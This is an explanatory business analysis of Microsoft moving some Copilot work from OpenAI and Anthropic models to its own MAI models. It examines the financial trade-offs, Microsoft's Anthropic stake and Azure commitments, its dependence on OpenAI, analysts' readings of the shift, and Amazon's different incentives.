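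Microsoft's shares in Anthropic are Class N shares, which Anthropic issues mainly to its business partners. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but almost no voting rights, and they generally convert to ordinary shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. They therefore give Microsoft almost no say in how Anthropic prices Claude.

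*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. At that price, Microsoft's new shares had gained $71 million. Each further $10 rise in the share price would add about $120 million, which is small compared with the $36.6 billion Microsoft earns in a quarter.

Microsoft probably gained more from the offering through the shares it already owned. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, which may be why Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in the June quarter. The November offering valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion based on the shares then outstanding, or $1.51 trillion including shares it may still have to issue to employees, Amazon and others. The larger figure is more comparable with May's because private valuations normally include such shares. By that measure, and after subtracting the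 new money Anthropic raised, existing shares had risen by roughly 45% since May.

If Microsoft had invested the full $5 billion by June, and the $3.2 billion was its only gain so far, its stake was then worth $8.2 billion, or a little under 1% of Anthropic. At the offering price, it would have been worth about $12 billion. The stake could be worth much less than that if Microsoft had invested only part of the money, or more if it had recorded earlier gains. Microsoft's results for the December quarter should make the value clearer.

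### Anthropic's Azure commitment

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Azure capacity and could contract for up to one gigawatt more. That minimum had risen to $44.9 billion in an amended filing of 2 November 2026, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus just over two weeks later. Anthropic increased its commitment in the same year that Suleyman said he wanted to stop paying Anthropic.

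Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the computers. It can cancel the whole contract only if Microsoft breaches it, but it can cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving behind schedule, so late delivery is a real possibility.

The minimum averages about $7.1 billion a year over the contract. The January estimate put Microsoft's bill for Claude at nearly $500 million a year, and Anthropic's prospectus suggests it was no more than about $3.2 billion a year in early 2026. Microsoft should therefore receive considerably more from Anthropic than it pays, though it has to spend heavily on data centres to earn that money.

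Microsoft also keeps a fee when its cloud customers buy Claude through Azure. Anthropic got 11% of its revenue from sales of Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2023, and about 44% between January and September 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### How much does Microsoft depend on a few AI customers?

At the end of June 2026, customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of business that Microsoft had not yet delivered, 84% more than a year before. Excluding OpenAI, this backlog grew by 25%.

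These percentages give a rough estimate of OpenAI's share of the backlog. The total a year earlier must have been about $368 billion. If none of that was OpenAI's, the other customers' contracts grew by 25% to about $461 billion, which leaves $217 billion, or 32% of the current total, for OpenAI. OpenAI already had contracts with Microsoft a year earlier, so its real share was larger.

The 25% is also a little flattering because it excludes OpenAI but not Anthropic. If Microsoft counted all of Anthropic's original $30 billion commitment, Anthropic accounted for at least 8 of the 25 percentage points. But in the more recent June quarter, all the growth in the backlog came from customers outside the frontier model companies, according to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. Microsoft reported a backlog of $677 billion at the end of September, practically unchanged.

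Past revenue was less concentrated than the backlog. Hood said that nearly 90% of the year's $214 billion of cloud revenue came from customers other than the frontier model companies. OpenAI's $24.1 billion alone would be 11% of the total, so Anthropic and the others can't have contributed much. Anthropic's minimum payments had not yet started. In the September quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion equalled nearly 16% of cloud revenue, assuming Microsoft counts all of it there. Microsoft is therefore becoming more dependent on OpenAI's spending while it tries to rely less on OpenAI's models.

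The proportion is much higher within Microsoft's AI business. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of Microsoft's filings that reached the number in the title. A simple check gives a similar result. Microsoft said in April that its AI business was bringing in more than $37 billion a year, and $24.1 billion is 65% of that. Neither percentage is exact, because the $37 billion is a yearly rate at a single moment, the $24.1 billion is a twelve-month total, and Microsoft hasn't said exactly which sales it counts as AI.

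### What Microsoft loses when Copilot stops using Claude

Lina Khan opened an inquiry into deals between cloud companies and AI developers when she led the US Federal Trade Commission. She said the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

For Microsoft, the conflict is easiest to see with a single dollar. Suppose Microsoft pays Anthropic $1 a year for some routine Copilot work and then moves that work permanently to an MAI model. The example uses these assumptions:

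- Running the MAI model costs 15 cents. At published prices, a small MAI model costs about 11 cents for work that costs $1 with Claude Sonnet 5, and the rest allows for some requests that need repeating.
- Anthropic spends 58 cents less on computing, because that is how much of each dollar of revenue it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A fifth of the reduction, about 12 cents, falls on Azure, and half of that would have been profit for Microsoft.
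- Anthropic's market value falls by $22, because the offering valued it at about 22 times its yearly revenue. Microsoft owns 1% of the company, so its stake loses 22 cents, once.

| Effect on Microsoft | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to Anthropic avoided | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Cost of running the MAI model | −$0.15 | −$0.15 |
| Profit lost on Azure | −$0.06 | −$0.06 |
| Fall in the value of the stake | −$0.22 | None |
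| **Total** | **+$0.57** | **+$0.79** |

Microsoft gains overall because it keeps all of the saving but bears only a small part of Anthropic's loss. Anthropic spends most of its computing budget with other suppliers, and others own 99% of its shares. Microsoft would need to own more than about 3.5% of Anthropic before the fall in the value of its stake cancelled even the first year's gain.

If Microsoft moved all the work behind a $500 million bill to its own models, it would save about $425 million a year after paying to run them. It would lose about $29 million a year in Azure profit and a one-time $111 million on its shares.

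The Azure loss could easily be smaller. Anthropic has to pay its minimum anyway, so Microsoft loses Azure revenue only if Anthropic would have bought more than that. While other customers are waiting for Azure capacity, Microsoft can also rent them any computers Anthropic doesn't want.

The loss on the shares is harder to predict. If investors took Microsoft's decision as a sign that other large customers would leave too, Anthropic's value could fall by much more than 22 times the lost revenue. A 1% fall in a $1.5 trillion valuation would cost Microsoft about $150 million on a 1% stake. That is still well below what Microsoft would save in a year on a $500 million bill for routine work.

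OpenAI is different because Microsoft owns much more of it. If losing a dollar of yearly revenue also took $22 off OpenAI's value, Microsoft's 27% stake would lose about $6 in value, which is seven years of savings at 85 cents a year. But this applies only where Microsoft pays OpenAI for Copilot's use of its models. Replacing the models Microsoft runs itself under its licence probably takes little revenue from OpenAI, so the stake should lose little value.

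Nadella has said that Microsoft is an operating company first. In Anthropic's case, putting the business ahead of the investment makes financial sense, because lower Copilot costs raise operating profit every year, while a gain on the shares happens once and becomes cash only if Microsoft sells them. In July, Hood listed the $3.2 billion Anthropic gain among the unusual items that investors should set aside when judging the quarter.

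By the same figures, if another company spends an extra dollar a year on Claude, Microsoft gets about 6 cents of Azure profit a year and 22 cents on its stake in Anthropic, plus a fee if the customer buys through Azure. Microsoft can therefore benefit from Claude's growth at other companies while using less of it in its own products.

### What if OpenAI could not pay?

OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills at the end of September, up from $6.0 billion in June, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is about 66 days' worth of the quarter's revenue, which is not unusual between large companies, so it doesn't by itself suggest that OpenAI was struggling to pay. If OpenAI never paid, Microsoft would lose about 16% of one quarter's operating profit.

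The larger danger comes from the computers Microsoft is buying and building for future demand. It expected to spend about $175 billion on capital investment in 2026 and to roughly double its computing capacity in two years. The contracts in its backlog run for 2.3 years on average, weighted by size, while Microsoft now spreads the cost of a data centre building over 25 years. It therefore needs customers to keep renewing long after today's contracts end.

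On the July earnings call, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Hood said Microsoft could buy fewer chips and delay fitting out new buildings. She also said that its own applications use the same infrastructure as Azure and that it has customers in many countries and industries. Nadella mentioned a book called *1873*, presumably about that year's financial panic, which followed a boom in railway building. He called the mix of customers "super important" and said a company had to "run an efficient railroad".

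How well these protections work would depend on why OpenAI couldn't pay. Suppose it cancels $10 billion a year of Azure computing because its customers have moved to Claude or Gemini. Those models need computers too, so Microsoft might rent out 90% of the capacity at the old price and lose $1 billion a year. If OpenAI cancels because demand for AI has collapsed everywhere, Microsoft might rent out only 40% of it, at half the price, and lose $8 billion a year. Having many customers would help much less then, because most of them would be cutting back too. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would probably also lose much of its value.

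Microsoft could use some of the spare computers to run Copilot and train MAI models. That would cost less than buying new ones, but it would not replace OpenAI's payments.

For now, Anthropic looks able to meet its commitments. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September and expects to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. About $70.7 billion of its commitments to all suppliers fall due within twelve months of that date. Its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, so it will need to keep growing to meet them. OpenAI, a much larger Microsoft customer, has not published similar accounts, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for it.

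Nadella has been unwilling to give all of Microsoft's capacity to one customer, which has limited the company's exposure, but OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue still rose. Microsoft could reduce that share by selling more to other customers, and its new contracts were shifting toward them in the June quarter. But if OpenAI pays its $250 billion commitment in full, it will remain among Microsoft's largest customers for years.

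## How do observers read the shift?

Most reporters who covered the switch explained it as a way to cut the cost of routine work. They differ over whether Copilot's users will get worse answers and over what else Microsoft wants from the switch. Some see it as preparation for future negotiations, some as a bet that models are becoming interchangeable, and others as a late attempt to recover from relying too much on OpenAI. Microsoft's share price doesn't clearly show what investors thought. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have commented publicly on the change in Excel and Outlook.

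### Cheaper models at the same price

Few people dispute the cost motive, because Suleyman stated it openly in June. Allison Francis's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* (Channel Insider, 2026) argues that matching results on routine work at a lower cost would be "a pretty huge financial advantage" for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Campus Technology goes further and sees evidence that Microsoft's strategy is moving beyond the pursuit of frontier models. This is only partly right, because Microsoft was cutting costs with small models while Suleyman still aimed to reach the state of the art by 2027.

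Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, adds a second motive, data residency, or control over where customer data is processed. Stan attributes this motive to Bloomberg, but other accounts of Bloomberg's report, including Wheatley's and Channel Insider's, mention only cost. The motive is plausible in the case of Claude, which Microsoft initially left off by default in the EU and the UK, but Microsoft has since announced that it is bringing Claude into its EU Data Boundary.

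The most critical account is The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, which warns that customers may pay the same for weaker AI. It also suggests that Microsoft could make MAI models the default and charge extra for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. GitHub Copilot already works somewhat like this, since requests to more expensive models use more credits, but the seat price of Microsoft 365 Copilot has included Claude.

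Microsoft's own figures do not show a decline in quality. On the July earnings call, Microsoft reported that Copilot's satisfaction scores had doubled over three quarters to a record high. They rose by nearly another 20% the following quarter, according to a transcript of the October call, *Microsoft Corporation* (2026).

But these are averages for the whole product. If MAI models answered one prompt in a thousand and users disliked every answer, the average would hardly move. Copilot also gained better models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same months, which could also have raised satisfaction. To test The Decoder's warning, Microsoft would have to compare satisfaction with the same kinds of Excel request before and after the switch. It has said only that feedback on the most common tasks was comparable to feedback on GPT-5.6.

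### Preparing for the end of the OpenAI licence

In his June interview with Nadella, Stratechery's Ben Thompson treated the end of the OpenAI licence as a deadline for Microsoft. Wheatley's account of the July switch also ends with Microsoft's discount and the licence's 2032 expiry. If they are right, saving money in Excel today matters less than showing that Microsoft can manage without a supplier.

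Nadella accepted Thompson's premise, but the timing supports it only weakly. Microsoft had more than six years left on its OpenAI licence, and moving tens of thousands of prompts a week in 2026 will give it little leverage in talks around 2031. Anthropic's prices are a more immediate reason to act, because Microsoft pays them now and has announced no comparable licence for Claude.

Moving routine work to its own models may also give Microsoft less bargaining power with OpenAI than the volume of that work suggests. Suppose Copilot sends OpenAI 100 requests, 80 easy and 20 hard, and losing OpenAI's answers would cost Microsoft 1 cent for each easy request and 20 cents for each hard one, or $4.80 in all. Moving the 80 easy requests to MAI models would cut that potential loss by only a sixth, to $4. For the hard requests, Microsoft gets more bargaining power from being able to use Claude.

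### Are models becoming interchangeable?

Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, calls Microsoft's effort to make every model replaceable "perhaps a nod toward the commoditizing nature of AI models". On this view, customers come to buy models from the cheapest supplier, as they do electricity, and the profit goes to the company that owns the application and holds the customer's data. Sofi and The Wall Street Journal made similar arguments about Nadella's advice to other companies.

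Hess (2026), in *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic models for its own in apps*, thinks Microsoft probably wants to strengthen its position as an AI provider as well as reduce its spending. A company that sells its own models has less to gain from a collapse in model prices than one that only uses them.

Customers are using a wider mix of models. Microsoft said in July that the number of customers building with models from several suppliers had grown fivefold since the start of the year. In October it reported that revenue from open-source models on Foundry had grown tenfold in a year, though it did not give the starting amount.

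Some evidence also suggests that customers value the product around the model. Zac Paulson, vice president of technology at ABM Technology Group, which sells and installs Microsoft's products, told Millward that having 27 different places to go for IT products was "emotionally taxing" and that Microsoft could be "the one place". A buyer who thinks like this may not care much whose model answers a question in Excel.

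The evidence on prices suggests that customers care which model they use, even when they can easily replace it. When goods become interchangeable, sellers usually undercut one another, but Amy Hood said in October that Foundry had benefited from higher revenue per token. Customers may have moved to more expensive models or paid more for similar ones. In either case, they were not simply choosing the cheapest. Nadella said on the same call that big advances in OpenAI's models had directly helped Azure's sales of them.

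Owning the application may not be safe either. *美股集体上涨，美股科技七巨头齐跌，微软跌超2%* (2026), a 9 July market report in the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻, included the news that Starbucks was using AI to reduce its dependence on software from Microsoft and IBM. If many companies can do this, some of the profit from software could go to AI developers or stay with customers.

### A late recovery from relying on OpenAI

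Thompson also suggested to Nadella that Microsoft had been "lulled to sleep" by its partnership with OpenAI and now had to adjust. The best evidence is GitHub Copilot. Thompson pointed out that Microsoft was first to market with AI that completes a programmer's code and that everyone assumed it had won, but now it was talking about catching up.

Nadella largely agreed with that history. He credited Anthropic with introducing a model and a new approach, the "agent loop", in which a model takes an action and uses the result to choose the next one. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's best models throughout this period, but a competitor still changed the market. Nadella also wished Microsoft had better anticipated how much work agents would do on GitHub, whose reliability had suffered.

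He still defended the partnership, pointing out that Microsoft was now competing with companies he would not have heard of in 2018. Without OpenAI, Microsoft might not have had an early coding assistant or Copilot.

Microsoft's recovery is late, but "lulled to sleep" is not quite the right description, because Microsoft accepted the dependence knowingly, expecting to gain more than it lost. Nadella's 2022 email about IBM shows that he had seen the danger, and Microsoft's contract apparently restricted the company's own work on the most general models until October 2025.

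### Can Microsoft keep pace with the frontier laboratories?

The Decoder is sceptical. It writes that the benchmarks published with MAI-Thinking-1 showed it far behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek had released that model six months earlier, in December 2025, and it was not the best available even then. By this comparison, Microsoft's flagship was well over six months behind the leaders when it was announced.

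Thompson also said that Microsoft was committing a much smaller share of its free cash flow to capital spending than its rivals were, and asked whether it had underinvested. "Not really," Nadella replied, and defended the way Microsoft divides its computing capacity. But that division means the researchers building MAI models compete with paying customers for chips.

Microsoft's stated ambition has become more modest. When Thompson asked in June whether Nadella envisioned MAI models as fully competitive with the best general models, Nadella answered, "They are." By October the goal was to match the leading models within three to six months of their release. Microsoft added six models from OpenAI and Anthropic to its workplace Copilot between late July and mid-November. A model six months behind in mid-November would have matched what was available in mid-May, before any of those models was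 available.

Microsoft has shown signs of progress since The Decoder's article. Nadella said in October that MAI-Base-2, the general model behind Microsoft's next releases, outperformed the other open-weight models Microsoft had tested. He also said it was 4 to 12 times as efficient to train as those models, measured by the results it gets from a given amount of computing. That helps a company that spends less than its rivals, but open-weight models are not the most capable models available. Microsoft AI's November results, which put its new coding model within 4% of Claude Opus 5.5, are better evidence of whether Microsoft can compete at the frontier, at least for programming.

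Adding a tax column in Excel does not require a frontier model, so Microsoft can save money on such work even if The Decoder is right. It would have much more trouble replacing Claude and GPT on the hardest tasks, where its suppliers have the most bargaining power.

### Is it too small to matter yet?

Stan calls the change "incremental rather than a clean break" and writes that OpenAI and Anthropic still handle most of Copilot's work. Some headlines were more dramatic. Wheatley's says Microsoft is "reportedly ditching" its suppliers' models, though his article calls the prompts a small fraction of the total. Francis describes the change as a small slice of Microsoft's AI work but finds the direction "hard to miss".

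Stan's description is the most accurate for early July, when MAI models were probably handling well under 1% of Copilot's prompts, but that share could grow quickly. If Excel and Outlook sent 50,000 prompts a week to MAI models in July and the number doubled every month, it would pass 3 million a week by January. That would be 1% of all Microsoft 365 Copilot prompts, assuming ten prompts per seat each week. Nobody has published a second count, so the actual growth rate is unknown.

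Using MAI models for a large share of the work does not guarantee a large saving. Microsoft said in October that its MAI security model ran more than 40% of the scans in its code scanner, at 18% lower cost per scan. If the 18% applies only to the scans that used the MAI model, the scanner's total cost fell by about 7%.

### What did investors do?

*Microsoft (NASDAQ:MSFT) Trading Down 1.4%* (Lincoln, 2026) reports that Microsoft's shares closed at $388.84 on 7 July, the day of Bloomberg's report, and traded at $383.34 the next day, down 1.4%. About 25 million shares changed hands, 35% fewer than in an average session, which does not suggest that investors rushed to respond to important news.

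This fall is poor evidence of how investors judge the MAI models. A drop of $5.50 a share takes about $40 billion off Microsoft's market value, which is 80 times the January estimate of what it pays Anthropic in a year. The Excel and Outlook switch was far too small to justify such a loss, and since it was meant to save money, a fall would be a strange response.

Other news also soon moved Microsoft's shares. They fell more than 2% in early trading on 9 July, when 每日经济新闻 reported the Starbucks story. IBM was down 5.8%, and ServiceNow, Adobe and several other software companies also fell, so investors seem to have been worried about software in general.

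Three weeks later, on 30 July, Microsoft's shares rose 15.5%, their biggest one-day gain in nearly 18 years. Nadella had praised the MAI model in Excel on the previous day's earnings call. AP's *Microsoft’s best day since 2008 leads US stock markets* (2026) attributes the rise to better profits than analysts had expected, strong growth at Azure, and the absence of a big increase in planned AI spending. It does not mention the MAI models. Meta fell 8% the same day after reporting weaker profits than expected and raising the lower end of its spending forecast. Cheaper models may eventually help Microsoft restrain its own spending, but this connects them only indirectly to the share rise.

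Analysts' questions are a better guide to what investors wanted to know. Investors were already worried about profitability in April, when Brent Thill of Jefferies asked about AI's effect on margins and Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked about the move to usage-based pricing, according to Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Microsoft’s Q1 Earnings Call*.

On the July call, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked about overbuilding, and Karl Keirstead of UBS asked about customers moving to open and custom models. Keirstead's question came closest to the issue behind the Excel switch, which is who keeps the profit when a cheaper model replaces another. Nadella gave resilience as well as cost as a reason to have several models, saying that a company whose model goes away "can't be left high and dry".

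When model choice came up again in October, Nadella told analysts that customers could make OpenAI's and Anthropic's models compete for individual coding tasks, according to AlphaSense. He also said that Copilot Fusion ranked second or third on a coding benchmark at a much lower cost. His answer was about selling this choice to customers, not about how much Microsoft itself had saved in Office.

### How have OpenAI and Anthropic responded?

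OpenAI came closest to responding publicly two days after Bloomberg's report, when it announced that GPT-5.6 had become the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The report probably didn't prompt the announcement, because OpenAI and Microsoft had optimised the model together for office work, which must have taken much longer than two days.

Anthropic has not acted as if it were in a dispute with Microsoft either. It continued to provide new Claude models for Copilot and committed to buying more computing capacity from Azure. It has good reasons to avoid a public argument, since Microsoft is its customer, its distributor and one of its cloud providers.

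Both companies also sell directly to the businesses that buy Copilot. Programmers can use OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code instead of GitHub Copilot. For office work, Anthropic has its own version of Cowork, which Thompson told Nadella runs on the user's PC. Microsoft's version runs in the cloud and adds the permissions and controls that large companies want. A customer that values Anthropic's newest features more than those controls could buy from Anthropic instead.

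OpenAI was expanding its business sales before the switch became public. Channel Insider reported on 8 July that OpenAI had recently launched its first formal partner network to spread its models and services. Such networks typically recruit consultants and resellers, which Microsoft has long used to sell its own software. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted more business customers anyway and was not retaliating for the loss of some Excel prompts.

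Microsoft can still benefit when customers choose these rivals over Copilot, because those customers may stay on its platform. Nadella said in October that all the major coding agents work on GitHub, where agents now open more than a third of pull requests (proposed code changes). He added that Codex and Claude Code were adopting a Microsoft system that limits what agents can do on a Windows computer.

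### How is Amazon's position different?

Amazon, like Microsoft, has conflicting interests in its AI suppliers. It supplies, invests in and competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic. It sells Claude and OpenAI's models through AWS and develops its own, including the Nova family. Wheatley lists Amazon among the large companies that were trying to reduce their AI bills in mid-2026.

Microsoft's licence is more unusual. Microsoft can run and adapt OpenAI's models through 2032, and Amazon has not announced a comparable right to the parameters of Claude or GPT. Microsoft can fall back on OpenAI's technology while it improves its own, but its own must be ready by the time the licence ends.

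Amazon has less incentive than Microsoft to stop using Claude because it owns more of Anthropic. Microsoft probably owns about 1%. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon and Google together were due to own nearly 30% after the November share offering. Suppose Amazon's part is 15%, and each dollar of yearly revenue that Anthropic loses takes $22 off its market value, as in the earlier example. For every dollar of yearly Claude spending it replaced, Amazon would then lose $3.30 on its shares, while Microsoft would lose 22 cents. At savings of 85 cents a year, Amazon would need nearly four years to make up its loss.

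Microsoft also sells Copilot in its Office apps at a fixed price per seat, so it usually bears the cost when an employee asks Excel another question. By contrast, an AWS customer who buys Claude by the token pays for each extra request. Amazon has fixed-price products too, such as its Alexa assistant, but it has no office software business on the scale of Microsoft 365.
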